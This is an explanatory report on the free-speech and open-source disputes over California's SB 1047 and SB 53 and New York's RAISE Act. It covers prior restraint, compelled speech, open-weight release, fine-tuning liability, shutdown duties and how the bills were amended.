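# How sponsors of frontier AI bills and safety advocates answered free-speech and open-source objections

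## The three bills and the people behind them

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators put forward three bills on the most capable AI models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bills address rare but enormous harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and they do not cover most AI companies. Critics still objected that the bills would restrain speech, force companies to speak, or end the release of AI models for anyone to download.

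The bills determine what they cover mainly by computing power. In this debate, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. When the debate began, that threshold was aimed at future models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, said the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

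### Open weights and fine-tuning

Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called its weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. When Meta released the weights of its Llama models, for example, a student could copy them to a rented machine, run them there, and keep them whatever Meta decided later. In these disputes, "open source" usually means publishing the weights in this way.

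Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. The same technique can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons, and if the weights are public, the original developer may never find out. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what its customers do, but publishing the weights gives up that control permanently. A rule that holds developers responsible for modified copies therefore burdens companies that publish their weights much more heavily.

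### What the bills required, and how they ended

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that legislators first debated was much tougher than the one they passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably ruling out that the model would make certain harms significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct, or comparably grave harms. Dangerous abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model counted too. A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to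 a new state office. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, a point on which the committee's staff corrected the bill's industry opponents. But that developer had to secure the weights, write and follow a safety protocol, and build a "kill switch" able to stop the model and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions, including lightly fine-tuned ones) on every computer. It also could not release the model for public or commercial use while an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

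Wiener narrowed the bill repeatedly over the following months, and both houses passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected chiefly that the bill sorted models by size and cost regardless of how people would use them. He did not dispute the need for some law, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework.

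SB 53 started out much smaller. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the version heard on 8 April 2025 protected employees who reported that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the developer had misled people about such a risk. It also required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These whistleblower rules applied only to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The bill also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers that Wiener had carried over from SB 1047. This version did not limit what developers could release or require them to publish anything about their models, and the committee had received no timely opposition.

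The publication requirements were added to the bill in July, after Newsom's experts had reported. By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill required the largest developers to publish a report on each new model and a framework for managing what the final text calls "catastrophic risks". Developers also had to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The bill was a disclosure law because it did not prescribe the safety practices themselves. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls California the first state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI.

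The RAISE Act stayed closer to SB 1047. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Its definition of a frontier model, in the bill text from the New York State Senate, also included models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of a larger one. The main duties, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, were to adopt a safety and security protocol before releasing a model, make the protocol available to the authorities, review it every year and disclose safety incidents. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes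 the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that the developer's model caused or materially enabled.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to bring in a second bill with the changes she asked for. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes this arrangement, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. The second bill replaced much of the original text with California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June 2025 version and the amended law differ a great deal, so readers have to check which one a writer means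 by "the RAISE Act".

The dates of the California floor votes below come from two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | California's Senate passes SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047 |
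| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 8 April 2025 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 53, then a whistleblower and CalCompute bill |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces amendments that expand SB 53 |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly (59–7) and the Senate (29–8) pass the final SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
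| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, subject to a rewrite |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the rewrite |
| 1 January 2027 | The rewritten RAISE Act takes effect |

### Authors and sponsors

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and the outside groups that formally back it are called its sponsors. In New York, the legislator is called the sponsor.

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's former seat in Congress, and Pho (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that he campaigned partly on his AI record. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores told Andrews that the bill largely copied promises big AI companies had already made voluntarily, and required "even less than what they promised".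 Strauss (2026) reports in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat* that Bores also ran for Congress, in Manhattan, and lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes presented the signing as a victory over technology lobbyists and venture capitalists who had spent millions to kill or weaken the bill.

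Three groups sponsored SB 1047, not all for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a short public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Encode Justice, now called Encode or Encode AI, began as a youth organisation under its founder, Sneha Revanur. Economic Security California Action works on economic power and had a different interest in the bill. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that launched SB 1047, the group's director, Teri Olle, complained of a market in the hands of "a handful of corporate actors" and praised CalCompute as a way to open it up, without mentioning catastrophes.

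That difference matters to the open-source dispute. Wiener's side did not see itself as hostile to openness. The same press release promised an advisory council to support "safe and secure open-source AI development", alongside cheap public computing for startups and academics. But many open-source developers concluded from the kill switch and the rules on derivatives that Wiener's side was hostile.

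Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed on as sponsors for SB 53, and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on policy for advanced AI, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. CalCompute seems to have remained Economic Security California Action's main priority, since the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) puts the computing cluster ahead of the safety rules in its account of the law. Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act in New York.

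### Speech, code and weights

The free-speech objections rest on two ideas within the First Amendment to the US Constitution, prior restraint and compelled speech. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs, and judges presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the Nixon administration's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing further instalments of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Compelled speech is speech that the state forces someone to make. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with a driver whom New Hampshire had punished for covering up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. Courts accept many compulsory statements in commerce, such as ingredient lists on food, so a compelled-speech objection depends on what the state makes people say and why.

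A release ban looks like a prior restraint, provided that publishing a model is speech. A duty to publish a safety framework looks like compelled speech, whether or not the model is speech. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) raises the possibility that the federal government will use the compelled-speech argument against New York's law. A legislator who drops a release ban and relies on disclosure instead therefore answers the prior-restraint objection but invites the compelled-speech one.

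The argument over whether publishing a model is speech draws on earlier court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence before anyone could put strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, challenged the rule. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor's encryption programs, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that code also makes machines do things, which gives the government more room to regulate it. *Bernstein* is the weaker precedent because the full court withdrew the panel's opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government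 loosened its rules before a rehearing took place.

*Bernstein* and *Junger* are hard to apply to model weights, which neither case involved. Nobody writes weights line by line, and nobody can learn the author's idea by reading billions of numbers, so one can argue that they are more like an engine than a recipe. But researchers do publish weights to share their results with other researchers, who study and build on them, and most of these models produce language. Both sides in the fight over the bills could use the two cases to support their arguments.

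The three bills' authors, sponsors and allies answered their critics in three ways. They sometimes conceded a point and changed the text. They also argued, in public letters and legal arguments, that the critics had misread the bills or the Constitution. Finally, they tried to recruit people respected in the open-source and civil-liberties worlds to speak up for the bills.

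## What free-speech and open-source critics objected to

Critics made four objections to the bills. Two were constitutional arguments that a ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint and that a duty to publish statements about risk is compelled speech. The other two do not depend on the First Amendment. Critics feared that liability for other people's misuse, together with shutdown duties, would end the open release of large models, and that vague terms and record-keeping duties would give the state too much power over lawful uses. People often mixed these objections in public argument, but they rest on different premises, so changing a bill to answer one can leave the others unanswered.

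Trade associations and policy commentators made most of the explicit constitutional claims. Open-source organisations made practical arguments, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had backed Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code. EFF's letter on SB 1047 did not mention the First Amendment.

### A release ban as a prior restraint

The plainest version of this objection is in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology trade association. Chamber of Progress called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", the speech being code, and predicted a court challenge. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

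1. Code is speech.
2. A model's weights are code.
3. SB 1047 stops developers from publishing weights before the weights have hurt anyone.
4. The First Amendment almost never lets a government stop speech in advance.

For the first premise, Chamber of Progress cited two Supreme Court cases that do not quite fit. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court struck down a federal ban on indecent material online, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Both rulings protected what people read and play, and neither depended on whether code is speech. Will Rinehart, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, instead relied on *Bernstein* and *Junger*, which are much more relevant, in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024). He complained in May 2024 that almost nobody was discussing whether the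 bill was constitutional, and this was true even of some opponents. Chamber of Progress (2024) had formally opposed the bill two months earlier without raising the Constitution.

The second premise is harder to defend, because the encryption cases concerned source code that people write and read. Critics had two ways around this problem. One was to argue that a model's answers are speech, so a ban on releasing a model that would explain how to make a bioweapon also limits speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) described and rejected this theory in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. Jess Miers, a law professor and former Chamber of Progress lawyer, defended something like it in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. She compared generative AI services with social media platforms, which have a First Amendment right to decide what they display, and concluded that rules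 aimed at models would raise the same concerns.

The other way was to avoid relying on weights. The best example concerns a different bill, the ENFORCE Act, a federal proposal on exports of AI systems. On 21 May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2024), the EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about it. The four groups argued that a power to block exports would in effect be a power to ban online publication, because anyone abroad can download what a developer posts online. They admitted that there was "robust debate" over whether publishing some parts of a model is protected speech. But the act would have covered the whole system, including its source code, which *Junger* protects. A court might therefore apply heightened scrutiny, which would require the government to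 show that the danger is more than speculative and that the law is narrowly aimed at it.

The four groups thought the bill could fail on both counts. It applied to any AI system whose capabilities posed a serious risk to national security, and it mentioned biological and cyber weapons only as examples. Courts had upheld export controls on technical data about munitions, a far narrower category. The groups also knew of no evidence, beyond "speculative supposition", that AI appreciably increased these dangers. They asked Congress to make sure that an existing exemption for published software would cover openly released AI, but they did not ask it to drop the bill.

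This argument is more careful than the one Chamber of Progress made. It could also have been made against SB 1047, whose list of harms ended with a similar catch-all for comparably severe threats. But it would have been weaker there, because SB 1047's thresholds for harm were much tighter than "a serious risk to the national security", and because the groups were judging the evidence on the models of early 2024.

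The third premise is also problematic because SB 1047, unlike the encryption rules of the 1990s, did not require a licence. Developers judged the risk themselves, and the state could sue if they judged badly. The enforcement section gave critics better support for the label, since it let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction or even for the deletion of a model's weights. Rinehart called the legality of court-ordered deletion dubious. But the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that these remedies were available only after harm had occurred or when public safety was under imminent threat.

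The early text also barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, which may be why Chamber of Progress wrote of the "creation" of speech. Rinehart quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who saw a "good (though untested)" argument that the First Amendment protects training a model on lawfully gathered data.

The bill's restrictions on release became stricter while critics were making this objection. The text that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024 required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. Committee staff checked the word's definition in Merriam-Webster and worried that a developer could comply by trying its best not to release one. Their amendments prohibited such releases outright.

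### Risk statements as compelled speech

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) objected that the RAISE Act would compel speech. Patrick Hedger is policy director of NetChoice, a trade association that often challenges state internet laws in court. He sent the request to Governor Hochul on 17 June 2025, days after the legislature passed the bill.

Hedger's argument starts from the duty to describe methods that "reduce the risk of critical harm". He argued that a company cannot describe such methods without taking a view on what harm its product might do, and that the state compels speech when it makes a business give its opinion of its own product's dangers. He took the second point from *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 appeals ruling in his own organisation's case against a California internet law.

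Hedger's objection depends heavily on its middle step. Companies must also publish ingredient lists, but those report facts. A safety protocol contains facts, such as which tests a company runs, but also judgements, such as which disasters are plausible and how much protection is enough. The objection is strongest against the judgements. Hedger gave it only one short paragraph, the last of five, after complaints about a patchwork of state laws, misplaced liability, vagueness and lost innovation.

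In early 2025, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made a similar argument against the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a bill on discrimination by AI systems. TRAIGA would have required developers to publish regular risk reports, and FIRE (2025) wrote that this would raise First Amendment concerns where the reports dealt with a model's expressive output. FIRE also feared that developers would weaken their models to avoid any answer that someone might find discriminatory or offensive. Both objections fit a discrimination bill better than a catastrophe bill, because a company must take sides on contested opinions to report whether a chatbot's answers are biased, but mostly not to report whether a model can help someone build a nerve agent.

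An early version of SB 1047 required developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, which was a harsher compulsory statement than anything in RAISE. Chamber of Progress noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, and complained that companies would have to vouch for a model before testing it. The EFF objected to criminal penalties for developers who failed "to predict the future correctly". That overstates the danger somewhat, since perjury ordinarily requires a knowing falsehood and the bill gave developers 30 days to report honest mistakes. Neither group called the certificate compelled speech, though it would have been a natural example.

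Miers worried that disclosure duties would make companies less candid. She argued that red teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses by attacking it as a hostile user would, works best in private. If an auditor or the attorney general may see every flaw that testers find, a company has a reason to test less, write less down and avoid learning about problems. On this view, a law that forces companies to speak about safety could leave the public knowing less. The worry is plausible, but Miers offered no evidence that reporting rules had had this effect on AI companies. She also made careless errors about the bill, describing a certification step that legislators had already removed and naming Google's BERT as a covered model. BERT is smaller than GPT-3, which by her own figures used about a thousandth of the computing power needed for coverage.

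### Liability, shutdown and open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them. If the law holds the developer responsible for what downloaders do, or requires it to be able to stop them, its only safe option is to keep the weights private. Open-source organisations cared most about this argument, which does not depend on any view about speech.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter of objection on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains and publishes models, and Hugging Face runs a site where developers share them. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that it would be unreasonable to expect more of an open model's developer. They objected in particular to a duty to identify tests that would give "reasonable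 assurance" against critical harm. Developers would have had to give that assurance for derivatives too, including versions that other people had not yet made.

Critics used the example of phishing, which means tricking people by email into giving up passwords. The EFF quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the link or attachment, which is never given to the model, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. The bill was about mass casualties and enormous losses, and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, connected phishing to a harm it covered. In a passage that Chamber of Progress reprinted, he described an attacker who wants to break into a city's wastewater plant. The attacker writes all the malicious code himself,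 but his English is poor, so he asks a model for a convincing message that appears to come from the plant's IT director.

Ball's example shows that a developer can contribute to an attack without being able to notice. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have held the developer responsible, because the early text counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model, and a skilled attacker can get his English corrected in other ways.

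The shutdown duty threatened open-source developers more directly. They could not shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, so they could not meet the original duty. Even the Assembly committee's staff, who were working to strengthen parts of the bill, called the duty a "source of constant consternation" for the open-source community.

The same staff supplied some of the best evidence for the critics' point about fine-tuning. Under the text they were analysing, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 training examples,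 which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, a user could begin to alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of data used to train it, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result. A change in behaviour is not the same as a new ability to cause a catastrophe, but the gap is so large that the critics' complaint does not depend on the exact numbers.

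Salib and colleagues, who defended the bill's constitutionality, agreed that developers probably could not take the required precautions with openly released weights, and that the bill therefore restricted some open releases. They added that it did so only when a developer could not certify that its model was reasonably safe.

It is harder to tell how much SB 1047 would have restricted open release. In a June 2024 letter, the International Center for Law and Economics and other free-market groups wrote that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". But the letter also complained that computing costs fall so quickly that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later for under $100 million and escape the bill. If so, open models as good as those of 2024 would soon have been exempt,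 and the bill would have restricted only the newest and most expensive models. That would still have been a real loss for open-source developers, but a smaller one than a phase-out.

The organisations behind the August letter also argued that the bill defined open-source models too narrowly, because many developers publish their weights with legal or technical limits on use, often to discourage harmful ones. They also objected that from 2027 a state office could decide which models the bill covered, without a firm duty to relax the thresholds as large models proved safe. They praised CalCompute but asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for many improvements, repeated the complaint about thresholds and asked Newsom to pursue alternatives.

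The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, made a stronger version of the open-source case when it opposed New York's RAISE Act on behalf of open-source developers. AI Alliance (2025) wrote on 10 June that the bill would "likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. The bill limited a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse to what the developer could reasonably foresee and prevent, but the AI Alliance considered those concepts untested and too uncertain to rely on. It argued that a cautious developer might forbid New York companies to use its models, so that startups the bill did not cover would have to pay for something they had been getting free or use older models. It did not name a developer that planned to do this. CCIA (2025), the trade group for the computer and communications industry, also asked Hochul to veto the bill because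 it would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control.

The AI Alliance also objected to the computing threshold itself, arguing that a count of operations was a bad proxy for risk because training methods become more efficient and smaller models were already competing with the largest. This argument is in tension with the rest of its case, because a rule that affects only the largest models does less damage to open-source AI if small models are nearly as good.

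### Vague terms and customer records

The EFF (2024) sent its letter on SB 1047 to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024, a week before the bill's hearing. The circulating copy comes from Context Fund, which opposed the bill, but the Assembly committee's June analysis also records the EFF's position as "support if amended".

Most of the letter is about unclear drafting. The bill defined a safety incident partly as a model engaging in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but it did not define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". It also included a catch-all for threats of comparable severity, and the EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, by what measure and with whose input. The EFF expected the uncertainty to favour the richest companies, which can pay lawyers to work out what a law requires. It also thought focusing on long-term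 catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Wiener's side had some reason to take the drafting complaint seriously, because the Senate committee's staff called the language "arguably overly vague". The staff noted that reasonableness is a common standard in negligence law, but said it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that its meaning became hard to determine. Wiener answered in 2024 that nobody could yet fully specify the right safety practices, so the bill had to leave room for them to develop. Hedger raised a similar objection to RAISE a year later, citing phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce".

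The EFF also objected to SB 1047's rules for companies that rent out computing power. The bill required operators of large clusters to identify any customer buying enough power to train a covered model. They had to record payment details, including card or cryptocurrency wallet numbers, and the IP address and time of each visit. They also had to keep "appropriate records" of their actions under these rules for seven years, give them to the state on request, and be able to shut down a customer's model in an emergency. Wiener defended the identity checks as a way to keep dangerous computing power from malicious actors and foreign adversaries.

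Few customers would have bought that much computing power, so the EFF objected mainly to the kind of power the state would acquire. The bill did not make clear when officials could demand records or a shutdown, and the EFF warned that this "opens the door to troublesome government control" over models with legal uses. The text could mean that operators had to hand over only their policies and compliance records, or that the state could ask for the customer files themselves. If it meant the latter, the bill might have conflicted with the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits what service providers may tell the government about their customers without a subpoena or court order. Rinehart reported that Kevin Bankston, a specialist in technology law, thought the customer rules appeared to violate that act.

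The EFF was less friendly to SB 1047 than its "support if amended" position suggests, because the amendment it wanted would have cut the bill down to CalCompute and removed nearly every safety rule. But its letter was not a First Amendment attack. The EFF knew how to make that argument, since it signed the ACLU's letter on ENFORCE two months later.

### Later positions of the civil-liberties groups

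The Assembly committee's June 2024 list of registered positions on SB 1047 has the EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, under "support if amended", and does not include the ACLU or FIRE. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 on 11 September 2025, its list did not include the EFF, the ACLU or FIRE, and Oakland Privacy had moved to outright support. Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to that month's amendments. A group's failure to register a position is also weak evidence that it was content with the bill.

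FIRE mentioned SB 1047 after Newsom's veto, but only in passing. FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be*, from spring 2025, lists it among several state AI bills that had failed. The article argues that legislators should rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination before writing new ones for AI, although FIRE did not endorse "any particular course of action".

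## Conceding by amendment: how SB 1047 was narrowed in 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times in 2024. BillSponsor's legislative tracker, *California Senate Bill 1047*, dates the first amended version to 20 March and the last to 22 August, six days before the Assembly voted. Most of the changes that mattered to open-source developers and free-speech critics came in three batches. Wiener made the first on 5 June, after the Senate passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote the second for its hearing on 18 June. Wiener offered the third in mid-August, as the bill went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. By then Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had told legislators which changes might win its support.

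The final version, called the enrolled text, was much more favorable than the March version to people who modify existing models. It did less for companies that wanted to publish the weights of a new frontier model, and some amendments left them worse off.

### Coverage and the kill switch

Before June, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as one that was. The second test could have applied to a small open-source group that found a cheap way to match a frontier model. Wiener's 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped that test and required that the computing power also cost more than $100 million.

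The 5 June version also began to narrow the shutdown duty. Earlier text required a developer to be able to stop every copy and derivative on all computers "within the custody, control, or possession of a person", which included other people's computers. The new text limited the duty to computers controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also made an exception for models distributed under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which indirectly describes an ordinary open-source licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exceptions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

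Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this wording with a requirement that a developer be able to stop the training of a covered model, the covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". The second item still referred to "a covered model" without specifying whose, but the enrolled text limited it to models the developer controlled. A developer could then publish its weights and still comply, as long as it could switch off its own machines.

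This concession answered its objection more completely than any of the others. Critics had said that open-weight developers could not comply with the original duty, but they could comply with the new one. The amendments were less favorable to people who rent computers. A cluster operator still had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The March version had limited this requirement to emergencies, and the June amendments removed the limit.

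### Who answers for a modified copy

The March version of the bill treated every modified copy of a covered model as a derivative, however much work someone else had put into it, and required the original developer to guard against the harm it might do. Under Wiener's 5 June version, a copy no longer counted as a derivative if someone fine-tuned it using more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

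The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned with more operations than that became a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. Staff doubted the number was right, for the reasons given earlier, but kept it and gave a state office the power to revise it from 2027.

The August amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the reasons for the changes on behalf of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and that no agency could change this. He added that only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, because a downloaded model may have an unknown history.

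The dollar floor mattered because computing power gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, which few startups would spend on fine-tuning. A few years later, the same number of operations might cost $3 million. A threshold based only on operations would eventually have covered small companies, even if the state never lowered it.

Under the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Calvin's summary mentions only the cost threshold.

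Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train a model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. One firm fine-tunes the model for $4 million and another for $40 million. At the same price per operation, the first firm uses 4 × 10^24 operations and the second 4 × 10^25.

| Version | Original developer | $4 million firm | $40 million firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Answers for its own model and both modified copies | Few duties, but the original developer must set reasonable conditions for it | The same as the $4 million firm |
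| 5 June | Answers for its own model and the $4 million copy | Few duties, as before | Its copy is no longer a derivative, but the text leaves unclear whether it is a covered model |
| 18 June | Answers for its own model and the $4 million copy | No developer duties | Full developer duties for its own version |
| Enrolled text | Answers for its own model; its position on the $4 million copy is uncertain | No developer duties, and no agency can impose them by changing the thresholds | Full developer duties for its own version |

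Under the enrolled text, a firm that spent $40 million fine-tuning another developer's model would have had to secure the weights, build a shutdown capability for the copies it controlled, and write and publish a safety protocol before it began. Before releasing its version, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records of its tests. It then had to undergo annual audits, submit annual statements to the attorney general, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The original developer had the same duties for its own model. It was no longer responsible for the fine-tuned version as a derivative, but its protocol had to consider the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous one.

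The uncertainty about the $4 million copy comes from an apparent drafting mistake. The enrolled text also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so the $4 million copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. That would have been a major concession, because removing a model's safeguards is cheap, and the original developer could have argued that it was not responsible for cheap modifications.

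The sponsors probably did not intend this. Calvin presented the floor only as a limit on who counts as a developer, and in the same document he discussed when the original developer would be responsible for a model that "a bad actor" had modified. A court could also have held the original developer responsible because its testing had to address the risks of modifications of any size, and a harm counted if the original model had "materially enabled" it. A cautious company would not have relied on the gap when deciding whether to release a model.

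### Information that anyone can find

Much of the information that could help an attacker is lawful to publish and easy to find. SB 1047's exemption for public information determined when a model's output of such material could count against its developer, so it was the part of the bill closest to ordinary free-speech disputes. The exemption changed twice in the summer of 2024 and again in SB 53.

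The Senate Judiciary Committee's March analysis described the original rule, under which a dangerous capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. This comparison applied to everything a model might do. If a model repeated a chemistry textbook, the developer could point out that an attacker could have got the same information by buying the book.

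The Assembly committee's staff thought the rule exempted too much. They said that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill because a person could as easily have used a knife. A stabbing spree would not cause $500 million of damage, but the same reasoning applies to larger harms. Wiener and the sponsors told staff that they had only meant to exempt information that a person could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore dropped the comparison with what a person could do without the model, and instead exempted harms caused by information that a model outputs "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

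The June exemption covered fewer kinds of help. In Dean Ball's phishing example, the developer had a good defence under the March text, but the new exemption would not have protected it because a newly written email is not information that anyone can look up.

The June text was more lenient about information itself, though. It did not matter how hard the information was to find or understand, so a developer could argue that a model that combined scattered virology papers into a plan for a weapon had only repeated public information. Staff admitted the wording was imperfect. It would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, a federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that information online had originally come from another AI model.

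The August amendments addressed both problems by limiting the exemption to information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" and came from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Calvin used the virology example to explain that if a model did the expert work of combining obscure papers and someone used the result to release a bioweapon, that would be a critical harm.

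The sponsors had a good reason for this change. If AI makes bioweapons easier to build, it will probably do so by finding and explaining published science, and an exemption for everything in a library would cover most of that danger. But the change strengthened the critics' argument that the bill regulated speech, because a scientist may lawfully publish such research and a teacher may lawfully explain it. The wording was also ambiguous, since an ordinary person can open a virology paper online without being able to use it. Calvin's explanation works only if "accessible" means something close to "usable", and a court might have read the word more literally.

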